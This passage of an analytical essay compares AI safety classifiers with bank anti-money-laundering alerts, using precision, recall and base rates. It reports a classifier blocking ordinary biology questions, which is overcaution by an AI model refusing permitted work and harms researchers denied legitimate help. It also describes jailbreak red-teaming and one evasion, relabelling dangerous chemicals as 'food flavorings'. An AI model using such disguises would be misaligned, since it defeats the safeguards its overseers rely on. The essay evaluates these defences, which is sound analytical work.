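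The 5 percent figure understates the blocking for people who work in biology. According to Anthropic, safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but that average includes sessions that never mention biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, gave the model 120 questions from a standard set of multiple-choice exams. The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one on natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the results fit Anthropic's own description of a block on nearly the whole field.

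For a scientist, a false alarm may do much more harm than wasting a little time. Anthropic reported at launch that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its drug design work by about ten times, and that 9 of 14 protein targets in one study had yielded strong drug candidates. If those results hold up, sending a drug researcher to a weaker model can delay a treatment, so not every false alarm is just a nuisance. An estimate of how many times worse a missed case of misuse is than a false alarm may be reasonable for a student's homework but far too high for a research laboratory, which is why Anthropic plans to loosen the safeguards for scientists it has vetted.

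A strict classifier also protects only against people who go through it. Blocking more harmless questions from the public doesn't help if someone gets the model without safeguards or if the filters are off. Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model without safeguards, for instance by stealing the files that contain it, although it didn't believe such states were making this a priority. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported on an eleven-month lapse that the company disclosed in its August risk report.

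### What the safety margin is for

Anthropic uses a safety margin because classifiers make mistakes. If it placed the boundary exactly where dual-use requests begin, some of those requests would get through, so it moves the boundary toward the clearly harmless ones.

The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic explained, in the context of cybersecurity, that many jailbreaks unlock only a little more than the classifier would normally allow. With a wide margin, the extra answers an attacker gets from a minor jailbreak are probably harmless, but without one they could be dangerous.

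Anthropic has adjusted the margin's size in line with the cost-ratio rule. It chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking, so a miss could do more harm.

The margin also affects what Anthropic counts as an error. Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block." When a vaccine researcher asks about a dangerous virus, the classifier is meant to block the request, so Anthropic doesn't count the block as a false positive. The definition given earlier does, because the researcher is innocent. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. That can be true even if most of the biologists whose requests the classifier blocks are innocent, because the restricted area is so broad.

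### What the 85 percent drop implies

By August, complaints about the biology block had become a running joke, according to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'*, which quoted one user joking that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made." On August 7, Anthropic announced the retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company for comments.

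Taken at face value, the drop means that the August classifier would block about 15 of every 100 biology requests the June one blocked. If Anthropic was right to release the other 85, no more than 15 of the 100 involved anything it still wanted to restrict. Many of those 15 probably came from legitimate scientists, so even fewer were real misuse. The June classifier therefore had very low precision, as Anthropic had expected.

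The first setting could have been right despite its low precision, because under the cost-ratio rule even one correct block in several thousand can be enough. Anthropic may have achieved the drop by moving the boundary and accepting more risk, in which case the new classifier would also miss more dangerous requests. Or the classifier may have become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, so that it could release harmless requests without also releasing dangerous ones. Anthropic describes some of both, saying that the boundary moved and that the classifier got better at "discerning subtle differences."

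Recall figures from before and after the change would show how much each contributed, but the August announcement doesn't give any. It says only that Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The launch announcement gave no recall figure for biology either, though it reported tests of the cybersecurity safeguards, including one in which Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful requests.

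This omission matters most to people who accept Anthropic's reasons for the original block. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, one additional miss cancels out the benefit of 10,000 fewer false alarms, so the 85 percent drop alone doesn't show whether the new classifier is an improvement.

It is also unclear what the 85 percent figure measures. In August, Anthropic described an 85 percent reduction in biology fallbacks across its products. In September, it said the safeguards fired 85 percent less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower September description is correct and those requests made up half of the original fallbacks, the total would have fallen by only about 43 percent, and up to 57 of every 100 June blocks could have involved material that Anthropic still restricts.

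On either description, a few weeks of work removed most of the blocks on everyday questions. If recall held up, the June setting was strict more because Anthropic had spent little time refining the classifier than because the questions were dangerous. That supports the company's claim that it accepted lower precision to launch earlier. It also means the strict setting was worth defending only as a temporary measure.

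The revision kept harder fields such as virology and toxicology restricted, and Claude Opus 5 answered those requests instead. In those fields a false alarm can delay medical research and a miss can help someone make a weapon, so both harms in the rule are serious and the right threshold is much harder to guess.

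## The case that better detection eases the trade-off

When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August, it may have accepted more risk, built a better classifier, or done some of both. That distinction matters most to people who hold the third view, who think much of the dispute over thresholds comes from crude detectors. A detector that separates misuse from legitimate use more cleanly can raise fewer false alarms and miss less misuse, so people who weigh those errors differently can support it.

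### Moving along a curve or to a better one

A detector's ROC curve plots its recall against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the detector to another point on the same curve. A better detector has a higher curve, because it catches more misuse at the same false-positive rate.

The table below adds a hypothetical better detector to the earlier example of 100 cases of misuse among 100,000. A false alarm again counts as 1.

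| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old detector, higher threshold | 40 | 100 | 500 | 400,100 |
| Old detector, lower threshold | 10 | 999 | 1,099 | 100,999 |
| Better detector, higher threshold | 10 | 100 | 200 | 100,100 |
| Better detector, lower threshold | 2 | 999 | 1,019 | 20,999 |

Someone who thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm would choose the better detector at its higher threshold and cut the total harm from 500 to 200. Someone who thinks a miss is 10,000 times as bad would choose the lower threshold and cut the harm from 100,999 to 20,999. Both are better off, but they still disagree about the threshold.

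They can also disagree about how to use the improvement. If the company keeps misses at 10 and cuts false alarms from 999 to 100, the person who fears misses most gains less than 1 percent. That person wants the company to leave false alarms at 999 and catch eight more cases.

Researchers often summarize a curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. But it also includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all innocent users. Two curves can cross, so the detector with the larger area may be worse at the threshold a company needs. Comparing one error rate while holding the other fixed is more useful.

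### How a rule and a learned model treat the same customer

Banks' fixed rules are often simple. *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection* (2021) describes rules that flag any transaction above a set amount, and others that flag a customer whose amounts or frequency depart too far from an average. For the restaurant owner who deposits $3,000 in cash on ten days out of fifteen, a bank might use these two rules, with invented settings:

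- Raise an alert if a customer makes at least five cash deposits of $2,000 to $10,000 within 15 days, and they total more than $20,000.
- Raise an alert if a customer's cash deposits over 15 days exceed their usual level by more than three standard deviations, a measure of how much the deposits normally vary.

The owner's deposits total $30,000, so the first rule raises an alert. If the owner usually deposits $27,000 in 15 days, with a standard deviation of $4,000, the second rule raises an alert only above $39,000. Neither rule depends on whether the restaurant is open. If it closed in the spring and the cash kept arriving at the same pace, both rules would give the same results.

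The bank could write another rule for closed businesses, and another for the next gap. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) describes keeping the rules current and deciding how much weight each deserves as "a Sisyphean task." The researchers, two of whom worked at Norway's largest bank, DNB, instead trained a model on DNB's past transactions. It estimates the probability that DNB would report a given transaction to the authorities.

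Their model consists of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the transaction and the people involved. The training software adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The model uses two months of account history, including the number and size of almost 30 types of transaction, such as cash deposits and salary payments.

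A model like this could tell the two restaurants apart. Suppose the odds that a transaction deserves a report start at 3 to 100, and repeated cash deposits triple them to 9 to 100. If the owner still pays wages and suppliers from the account, the model divides the odds by five, which gives a probability of about 2 percent. If those payments have stopped, it multiplies the odds by seven, which gives about 39 percent. The bank then has a reason to investigate the second owner first, even though the cash deposits are identical.

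DNB's real model started with 1,767 variables, including a customer's sex, age group and nationality, and how often their earlier transactions had led to alerts or reports. Such variables may improve the ranking, but they can also make an innocent customer look suspicious because of their nationality or because an old rule once flagged them.

### What banks have gained from learned models

Good public evidence is scarce. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) calls the research literature "relatively small and fragmented," and banks rarely share their data. The DNB study is unusually informative because it compares a machine-learning model with a bank's own system on real transactions.

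The researchers trained the model on 13,782 transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on 4,967 from the following six months. The test set contained 2,410 ordinary transactions that nobody had investigated and 2,557 that the bank's rules had flagged. Staff had reported 147 of the flagged transactions. Because the bank's system didn't rank its alerts, the researchers assumed that reviewing 80 percent of them would find 80 percent of the reported transactions.

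| Reported transactions found | Reviews under the bank's system | Reviews when the model ranks transactions | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | about 2,046 | about 1,008 | 51% |
| 95% | about 2,429 | about 1,565 | 36% |

At the 95 percent level, precision in the test set rises from just under 6 percent to about 9 percent. This is a clear improvement, but about ten in eleven of the model's flags are still wrong. The model also has its own trade-off, since going from 80 to 95 percent takes about 557 more reviews to find 22 more reported transactions. These precision figures wouldn't carry over to a whole bank, where ordinary transactions make up far more than half of the total.

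The study can't show that the model finds more crime. Every reported transaction in the data had first triggered one of the bank's own rules, so the rules had perfect recall by construction. The researchers labeled a transaction legitimate if no rule had flagged it. If the model had spotted real laundering among those transactions, that would have counted as a false alarm. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of this research, states that the model "detected 80% of suspicious cases," but that is 80 percent of the cases the bank had already reported.

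Many earlier studies trained models only on reported cases and ordinary transactions. Jullum and colleagues also included alerts that staff had investigated and dismissed. When they left out the dismissed alerts, the area under the curve for flagged transactions fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The model had learned to tell suspicious transactions from everyday ones, which is easy, but not from innocent ones that look suspicious. A detector's past false alarms are therefore useful training data, provided that staff were right to dismiss them.

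A bank can add a learned model without replacing its rules. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that runs transactions through 70 to 100 rules and then uses a model to score the alerts from some of the simpler rules. The bank tested closing the lowest-scoring alerts automatically. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) also adds a model on top of a bank's rules, to reduce false alarms rather than missed cases. This arrangement saves staff time, but it can't find anything the rules overlooked, and recall falls whenever the model closes a valid alert.

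HSBC developed an AI system with Google to detect financial crime and piloted it in 2021. In *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, the bank reports finding two to four times as much financial crime with 60 percent fewer false positive cases. HSBC's head of financial crime risk models told a 2025 conference that the system finds more than twice as many SARs as the old rules, according to O’Donogue (2025), in *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*.

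Those results would greatly improve both recall and precision, but the gain in precision depends on what fell by 60 percent. Google Cloud describes the same project as having cut alerts by that much, not false positives. Suppose the old system raised 1,000 alerts, of which 50 were correct, and the new one finds two to four times as many real cases, or 100 to 200. If total alerts fall by 60 percent, to 400, the new system's precision is 25 to 50 percent. If false positives fall by 60 percent, from 950 to 380, its precision is about 21 to 34 percent.

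The figures come from the bank that built the system and the company that sells it. Google Cloud's product page, *Anti Money Laundering AI*, notes that HSBC measured them. A doubling of SARs could also partly reflect a change in what staff choose to report. Still, a model that searches all transactions has a chance of finding cases the rules missed, so HSBC's claim is plausible even if outsiders can't check the size of the improvement.

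Central banks have tried to avoid the problem of unknown crimes by using simulated data. *Project Hertha* describes an experiment by the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. They simulated 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions to test whether analyzing a whole payment system would help banks that otherwise see only their own customers. The analysis helped banks find 12 percent more illicit accounts and improved detection of previously unseen criminal patterns by 26 percent.

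Because the researchers simulated the criminals, they knew exactly how many accounts each method missed, which no bank knows about its real customers. But simulated criminals behave only as the simulation allows, and BIS compared the new method with a model of banks' monitoring rather than with monitoring at real banks. The result is decent evidence that combining information across banks helps, but the 12 percent figure does not predict results at real banks.

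Supervisors can make it harder for banks to adopt a better detector. Suppose an old system finds 100 criminal customers, and a new one finds 95 of them plus 60 others. The new system is far better, but an examiner can point to five cases that the bank used to catch and now misses. The Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* argues that insisting on "No SAR/STR left behind" produces systems that raise too many alerts. The group represents large international banks, which would like to file fewer suspicious-activity reports, but it is right that a detector can improve overall while losing some old cases.

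The online bank Bunq took a related dispute to court after its supervisor, the Dutch central bank, objected to Bunq's data-driven approach to checking customers. In October 2022 the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal sided with Bunq on several points because the law left banks some freedom in how they met its requirements. It sided with the supervisor on others. The tribunal ruled on what the law allowed and did not decide whether Bunq's methods caught more laundering than fixed rules would have.

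Better detection would also help with the incentive problem that Takáts described. If laundering is rare and the bank's signal is right 80 percent of the time, then under his formula a workable fine exists only when monitoring a transaction costs less than about three times as much as filing a report. At 90 percent accuracy, the limit rises to about eight times.

### Screening in two stages

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new design for the classifiers that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it works:

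1. As the main model writes an answer, it produces large sets of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a danger score.
2. The system averages the score over recent tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, so that a single alarming word doesn't cause a flag.
3. If the average crosses a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier. This is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, that Anthropic trained for the task.
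4. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is too high. The formula is 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the cutoff is 0 and the virology student's exchange scores 2 on the probe, which is enough to escalate it. If the second classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the student gets an answer. If the second classifier gives it 1, the combined score is 1.55 and the system stops the answer.

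The probe adds very little computation because the main model has to compute the activations anyway. In an illustration using Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. Anthropic can therefore screen every exchange with the probe and run the more compute-intensive classifier only on those that look suspicious.

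In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its decisions didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99 percent of the escalated queries, much as bank analysts dismiss most of their software's alerts, but no person has to read the queries and the user doesn't have to wait for a review.

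Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new design adds about 1 percent to computation, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 version. Refusals fell by 87 percent from the 2025 version's rate of 0.38 percent. But the new design may account for only a small part of that fall, because when the researchers rebuilt the older design with their own settings, it refused 0.073 percent of production queries.

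The researchers also paid people to attack each system. They counted an attack as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious attacks found | Production queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
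| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system did better than the older design on both refusals and attacks, which is what a higher curve would produce. It refused more queries than the two-stage version without a probe and had a lower rate of serious attacks, but a stricter threshold alone might achieve that. Its clearest advantage over that version is that it costs about an eighth as much to run.

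The attack counts are also very small. At the older design's rate, testers would have found three or four serious attacks in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, there was about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none at that rate. Testers also miss some attacks. Experts outside the paid program found a single method that worked across questions against the version without a probe, though it took considerable effort and automated tools.

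A separate experiment gives better evidence of a higher curve, because it held the refusal rate fixed. The researchers set each classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and ran it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests. The probe and the small classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. They also did better than two ordinary classifiers together, because the probe tends to make different mistakes from a classifier. The researchers used the same test data to choose how much weight to give each score, which may slightly overstate the result, but averaging the two scores worked almost as well.

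Judging the answer together with the request also improved detection. Attackers had got past the older design by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings," so that the answer looked harmless by itself. The second classifier also receives the instruction, which makes the disguise easier to recognize. Like the bank model that detected missing wage payments, it does better partly because it has more relevant information.

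The overall refusal rate can be misleading for scientists, as it was with Fable 5. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did, although they all refused the same share of general conversation.

### OpenAI's image classifier

OpenAI released a classifier in November 2026 that detects images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones, and offered it free to organizations it has vetted. Platforms can already recognize known abuse images by matching their digital fingerprints, but new images have no fingerprint on file, so a classifier has to estimate whether they show abuse. People then review the images it flags, which is exceptionally unpleasant work, and each false alarm takes up more of their time.

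In a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52 percent of what it was, precision rises by a factor of

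1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.92

This matches OpenAI's statement that a flagged image is about twice as likely to contain abuse. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 showed abuse, its precision was 20 percent. The new one would flag 520 images to find the same 200, for a precision of about 38 percent, and false alarms would fall from 800 to 320. That 60 percent drop is larger than the 48 percent drop in flags because every flag removed was a false alarm.

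The comparison fits the third view well, since reviewers get fewer false alarms and OpenAI finds about as much abuse. But it doesn't give the recall of either tool, because the number of abusive images that both missed is unknown. The tools may also have found different images, in which case the new one would miss some that the old one caught.

Early users of the classifier reported results that measure different things. Reviewers at fal, an AI media company, confirmed that 72 percent of its high-confidence flags were new abuse material, a measure of precision at a strict threshold. SafetyKit found that it detected 90 percent of cases involving sexualized drawings or animations of children, a measure of recall for one kind of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that also depends on the company's rules on bans.

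OpenAI could measure recall on a separate test set because the US clearinghouse for reports of child abuse images gave it controlled access to past cases. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out a serious weakness in the published results. The main signal caught about 61 percent of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported. A good average can therefore hide much weaker protection for one group of children. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the missed images but also raise more false alarms, so the better remedy is to improve the classifier on the images it handles badly.

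The authors praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, since no other developer of such classifiers does, so outsiders can't tell whether competing tools have the same problem. At least one of the authors works at ROOST, which added the classifier to its free review software at launch. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video, and that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

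### When innocent and guilty cases look the same

None of these studies measured how much real misuse got past a detector in everyday use, or how much harm the detector prevented. DNB's researchers counted transactions that the bank had reported, and Anthropic counted attacks by people it had invited to try. Precision is easier to measure, because staff can check the alerts they receive. A company that improves only what it can measure may raise its precision by cutting false alarms and not notice that it has started to miss more misuse.

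Even a perfect classifier can't always tell attackers from legitimate users if its only input is the conversation. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask exactly the same question about a virus. If 1 in 10,000 people who ask it is an attacker, the best risk score the classifier can give each of them is 1 in 10,000. Unless the company knows something else about who is asking, it has to answer all of them or none, and that choice again depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

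This problem hardly arises with images of child abuse, which are illegal in most countries whoever has them, so the classifier doesn't have to infer why someone uploaded one. The restaurant owner is an intermediate case. The bank can't tell the purpose of the cash deposits from the deposits alone, but it can also look at the restaurant's wage and supplier payments. Dual-use biology is the hardest case, because an honest project and a dangerous one may involve the same steps for a long time.

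A low error rate also depends on what the company wants to block. The classifiers Anthropic described in January covered a narrow set of weapons questions. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it chose to block nearly all of biology. A more accurate classifier would have enforced that choice more consistently, blocking even more of scientists' harmless questions.

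## How rare misuse is, and what share of alerts can be right

The three views first disagree about what low precision means. People who want fewer alerts consider a detector broken if 95 percent of its alerts are wrong. People who accept many false alarms expect that figure when misuse is rare, and people who favor better detection think engineers can improve it. How much of the low precision is due to the detector depends on how rare misuse is.

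### What rarity does to precision

Precision follows from the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all cases that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not.

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million exchanges and 1 in 100,000 is harmful (an assumed rate). Its classifier catches 95 percent of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of innocent ones. The second figure is close to the share of queries that Anthropic's two-stage system marked for refusal in its December 2025 test. The classifier flags 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 innocent ones, so only about 2 percent of its alerts are right, a figure known as its precision.

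Perfect recall would barely raise precision, since only 100 of 5,100 alerts would be correct, which is still about 2 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would reduce false alarms to 500 and raise precision to about 16 percent. For half its alerts to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 105,000 innocent exchanges.

The next table keeps recall at 95 percent and changes the assumed base rate.

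| Assumed base rate | Harmful exchanges in 10 million | Precision if f is 0.05% | Precision if f is 0.005% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 66% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 16% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1.9% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The same classifier can have a precision of 66 percent or 0.2 percent, depending on how common misuse is among the service's users. Precision alone is therefore weak evidence of how good a classifier is.

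Recall divided by the false-positive rate is a fairer measure of the detector itself. In the example this ratio is 1,900, so an alert raises the odds of misuse 1,900-fold, from 1:99,999 to about 1:53. Under the cost-ratio rule, blocking all the flagged exchanges is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm.

If staff have to read every alert, at five minutes each, the tenfold improvement cuts their work from about 425 hours (5,095 alerts) to about 50 hours (595 alerts). If the classifier blocks automatically, the chance that it blocks an innocent exchange falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000, a difference many users wouldn't notice.

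### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

As bankers use the term, the classifier in the example has a false positive rate of 98 percent, not 0.05 percent. A bank's 95 percent and an AI company's 0.05 percent have different denominators, and someone who overlooks this may conclude that the AI company's detector is vastly better.

Redhead puts the share of monitored transactions that lead to a report below 0.005 percent. If 2 to 10 percent of alerts lead to a report, bank software raises alerts on at most 0.05 to 0.25 percent of transactions. This estimate is rough because one alert can cover several transactions, but it suggests that the software flags at most 1 in 400 transactions. The share of customers it flags at some point is higher, since each customer makes many transactions.

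The choice of unit also changes how large an improvement looks. The model in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* removed 80 percent of false alarms on real bank data and kept more than 90 percent of the correct alerts. If 95 of every 100 alerts were wrong to begin with, 19 wrong alerts and at least 4.5 correct ones would remain. The bank's "false positive rate", meaning the share of its alerts that are wrong, would fall only from 95 percent to about 81 percent.

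AI companies also use more than one denominator. In Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5, the figure of less than 5 percent is the share of sessions with at least one fallback. It combines cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. It includes fallbacks whether the classifier was right or wrong, so it is neither a false-positive rate nor a measure of precision.

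The figure is also a share of sessions, not of requests. If a session contains 50 requests and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fallback, about 5 percent of such sessions will include one. A developer who works in long sessions will see more interruptions than someone who asks one question, even if each request is equally likely to trigger a fallback.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects results from outside testers who ran the same model on fixed sets of tasks. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks that includes science, the rate was about 35 percent. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

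The testers were measuring the model's abilities, so nearly all these flags fell on innocent requests. The flag rates are therefore false-positive rates in the sense used here, though Anthropic meant to block most biology and would not count every flag as an error. The rates vary widely largely because the tasks differed. If biology made up 1 percent of a service's traffic and accounted for every false alarm, an overall false-positive rate of 0.05 percent would mean a rate of about 5 percent on biology requests.

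### Where the 95 percent figure comes from

Research papers often repeat secondhand figures for the share of bank alerts that are false positives. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* gives 95 to 98 percent, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* says the share can exceed 98 percent, both citing earlier publications.

The consultant Joshua Fruth made an earlier version of this claim in a 2018 commentary for Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence, *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states*. He wrote that reviewers close over 95 percent of alerts as false positives in the first phase, and that about 98 percent never lead to a SAR. He gave no source for either number, and he was arguing for a different method of detection. But he did separate the two figures, which matters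 because an alert can pass the first review, be investigated and still not lead to a SAR.

Redhead is a better source because he defines the term and says where his figures come from. Publications by the consultancies EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey give him a range of about 70 to 95 percent, so 95 percent is the top of the range and not a typical value. His interviewees most often said 80 to 90 percent, and their figures seemed to have barely changed in decades.

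One of those publications, EY (2018), includes survey data on what happened to the alerts. EY surveyed compliance leaders in late 2017, mostly about European operations. The average results differ greatly between lines of business.

| What happened to the alert | Retail banking | Corporate banking | Wealth management | Markets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| It led to a SAR | 14% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
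| It deserved investigation but went no further | 9.1% | 10% | 14% | 6.2% |
| A data error caused it | 1.1% | 15% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Staff dismissed it as not worth raising | 75.7% | 69% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

If an alert counts as correct only when it leads to a suspicious activity report (SAR), precision is 14 percent in retail banking and 0.2 percent in markets, where banks trade securities. If it counts as correct whenever it deserved investigation, precision is about 23 percent in retail banking and 6 percent in markets. The survey's percentages mostly differ by multiples of about 5 points, which implies roughly 20 respondents, so small differences between the columns mean little.

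The gap between retail and markets is too large to dismiss, and it has two possible explanations. EY's respondents generally blamed fixed rules, which they considered largely ineffective in markets. Detectable laundering could also be rarer in markets, which would lower precision even if the detector were equally good. Data errors caused 15 percent of alerts in corporate banking, and a bank could remove those alerts without deciding where to set its thresholds.

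### From an alert to a police inquiry

The House chairmen's 4 percent follow-up figure comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large American banks. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or about 4 SARs for every 100 alerts. Some SARs start with a tip from an employee who deals with the customer, so the share of software alerts that lead to a SAR may be lower. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60 percent of such tips lead to a report.

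The survey's second 4 percent figure is the median share of SARs that led to a law enforcement inquiry, among banks that record such inquiries. If that share applied to all 640,000 SARs, about 25,600 would have led to an inquiry, or one for every 625 alerts. But the median counts each bank equally, however many SARs it filed, and excludes banks that don't record inquiries. American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering* reported that law enforcement followed up on only 4 percent of the 640,000 SARs, which the survey doesn't establish.

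European figures are similarly low. Redhead cites a 2017 study by Europol, the EU's police agency, and interviews with former police officials for a 2019 study by RUSI, a security think tank. CFOtech UK, a trade news site, reports newer results from three countries.

| Reports covered | What the figure counts | Share of reports | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 19 US banks, 2017 | Led to a police inquiry at the median bank | 4% | Bank Policy Institute |
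| EU, 2017 study | Likely to have immediate investigative value | 10% | Redhead |
| Former officials' estimates, 2019 | Of immediate use | 1–2% | Redhead |
| Netherlands, 2024 | Identified as suspicious | under 3.5% | CFOtech UK |
| France, recent | Regarded as actionable | about 5% | CFOtech UK |
| Germany, recent | Investigated by law enforcement | 15% | CFOtech UK |

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the countries, because an actionable report meets a different test from an investigated one. In Germany, 95 percent of the cases passed on did not end in prosecution. If those cases are the same 15 percent of reports that police investigated, fewer than 1 report in 100 led to a prosecution.

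Newer American data doesn't give a comparable follow-up rate. FinCEN publishes counts of SARs filed in fiscal 2025 that included subjects of FBI investigations in five programs, such as complex financial crime and public corruption. The counts add up to about 20,000, or 0.4 percent of all SARs that year. This covers only part of one agency's work, and many other agencies search the same database.

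Anthony (2026), who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that reports started only about 275 tax-agency criminal investigations in fiscal 2025, which makes the system look even less productive. The 275 should be compared with the 4.8 million SARs, a ratio of about 1 to 17,500, rather than with all 28.7 million reports, three-quarters of which are automatic reports of large cash transactions. The 275 appears to cover only investigations that began with a SAR, since it equals his estimate of 2,631 investigations multiplied by FinCEN's 11.7 percent and then by 89.3 percent, the share of those that started with a SAR.

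One investigation can use many reports, so even that ratio isn't the share of SARs that are useful. FinCEN gives annual awards for cases that made good use of its data, and the 37 cases nominated in fiscal 2025 involved 16,172 reports, an average of 437 each. These were showcase cases, so the average for other cases is probably much lower.

Anthony is right to separate reports that start an investigation from reports that investigators look up later. Only the first kind brings police a case they didn't already have. He argues that police could get the information in the second kind with a warrant, although they would first have to know which bank to ask.

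### Why "no follow-up" doesn't mean "innocent"

The follow-up rate misses any SAR that police use without contacting the bank. In 94 federal court districts, for instance, the IRS heads or takes part in teams that meet regularly to screen SARs and other reports and assign leads. Police may also ignore a well-founded report because they are short of staff or have other priorities. When they do contact the bank, the customer may turn out to be innocent. The 4 percent therefore measures police interest rather than precision.

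Banks can't easily find out in other ways whether laundering occurred, because it has no direct victim to report it. When a thief uses a stolen card, the owner calls the bank. Launderers leave no such obvious sign, one specialist told Redhead.

This uncertainty applies to the alerts that analysts dismiss as well as the ones they report. In the American survey, about 15.4 million alerts did not lead to a SAR. If 1 percent of those alerts and half of the 640,000 SARs concerned real crimes, the dismissed alerts would include about 154,000 real cases and the SARs 320,000. Because there were so many dismissed alerts, analysts would have dismissed almost a third of the real cases they reviewed, even though only 1 percent of their dismissals were wrong.

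Sanctions screening is easier to check, because a bank can compare a customer's details with a list of named people and companies. The Bank Policy Institute's members reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004 percent when they screened wires and accounts, and some found no true customer matches. If that rate is a share of everything screened, true matches were 25 times rarer than misuse in the AI example.

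### How common AI misuse is

Neither Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 nor the August 2026 update on its biology safeguards gives a rate of real misuse for any field. Both give fallback figures, but a fallback shows only that a classifier reacted.

A company could estimate the base rate by turning the precision formula around:

base rate = share of exchanges flagged × precision / recall

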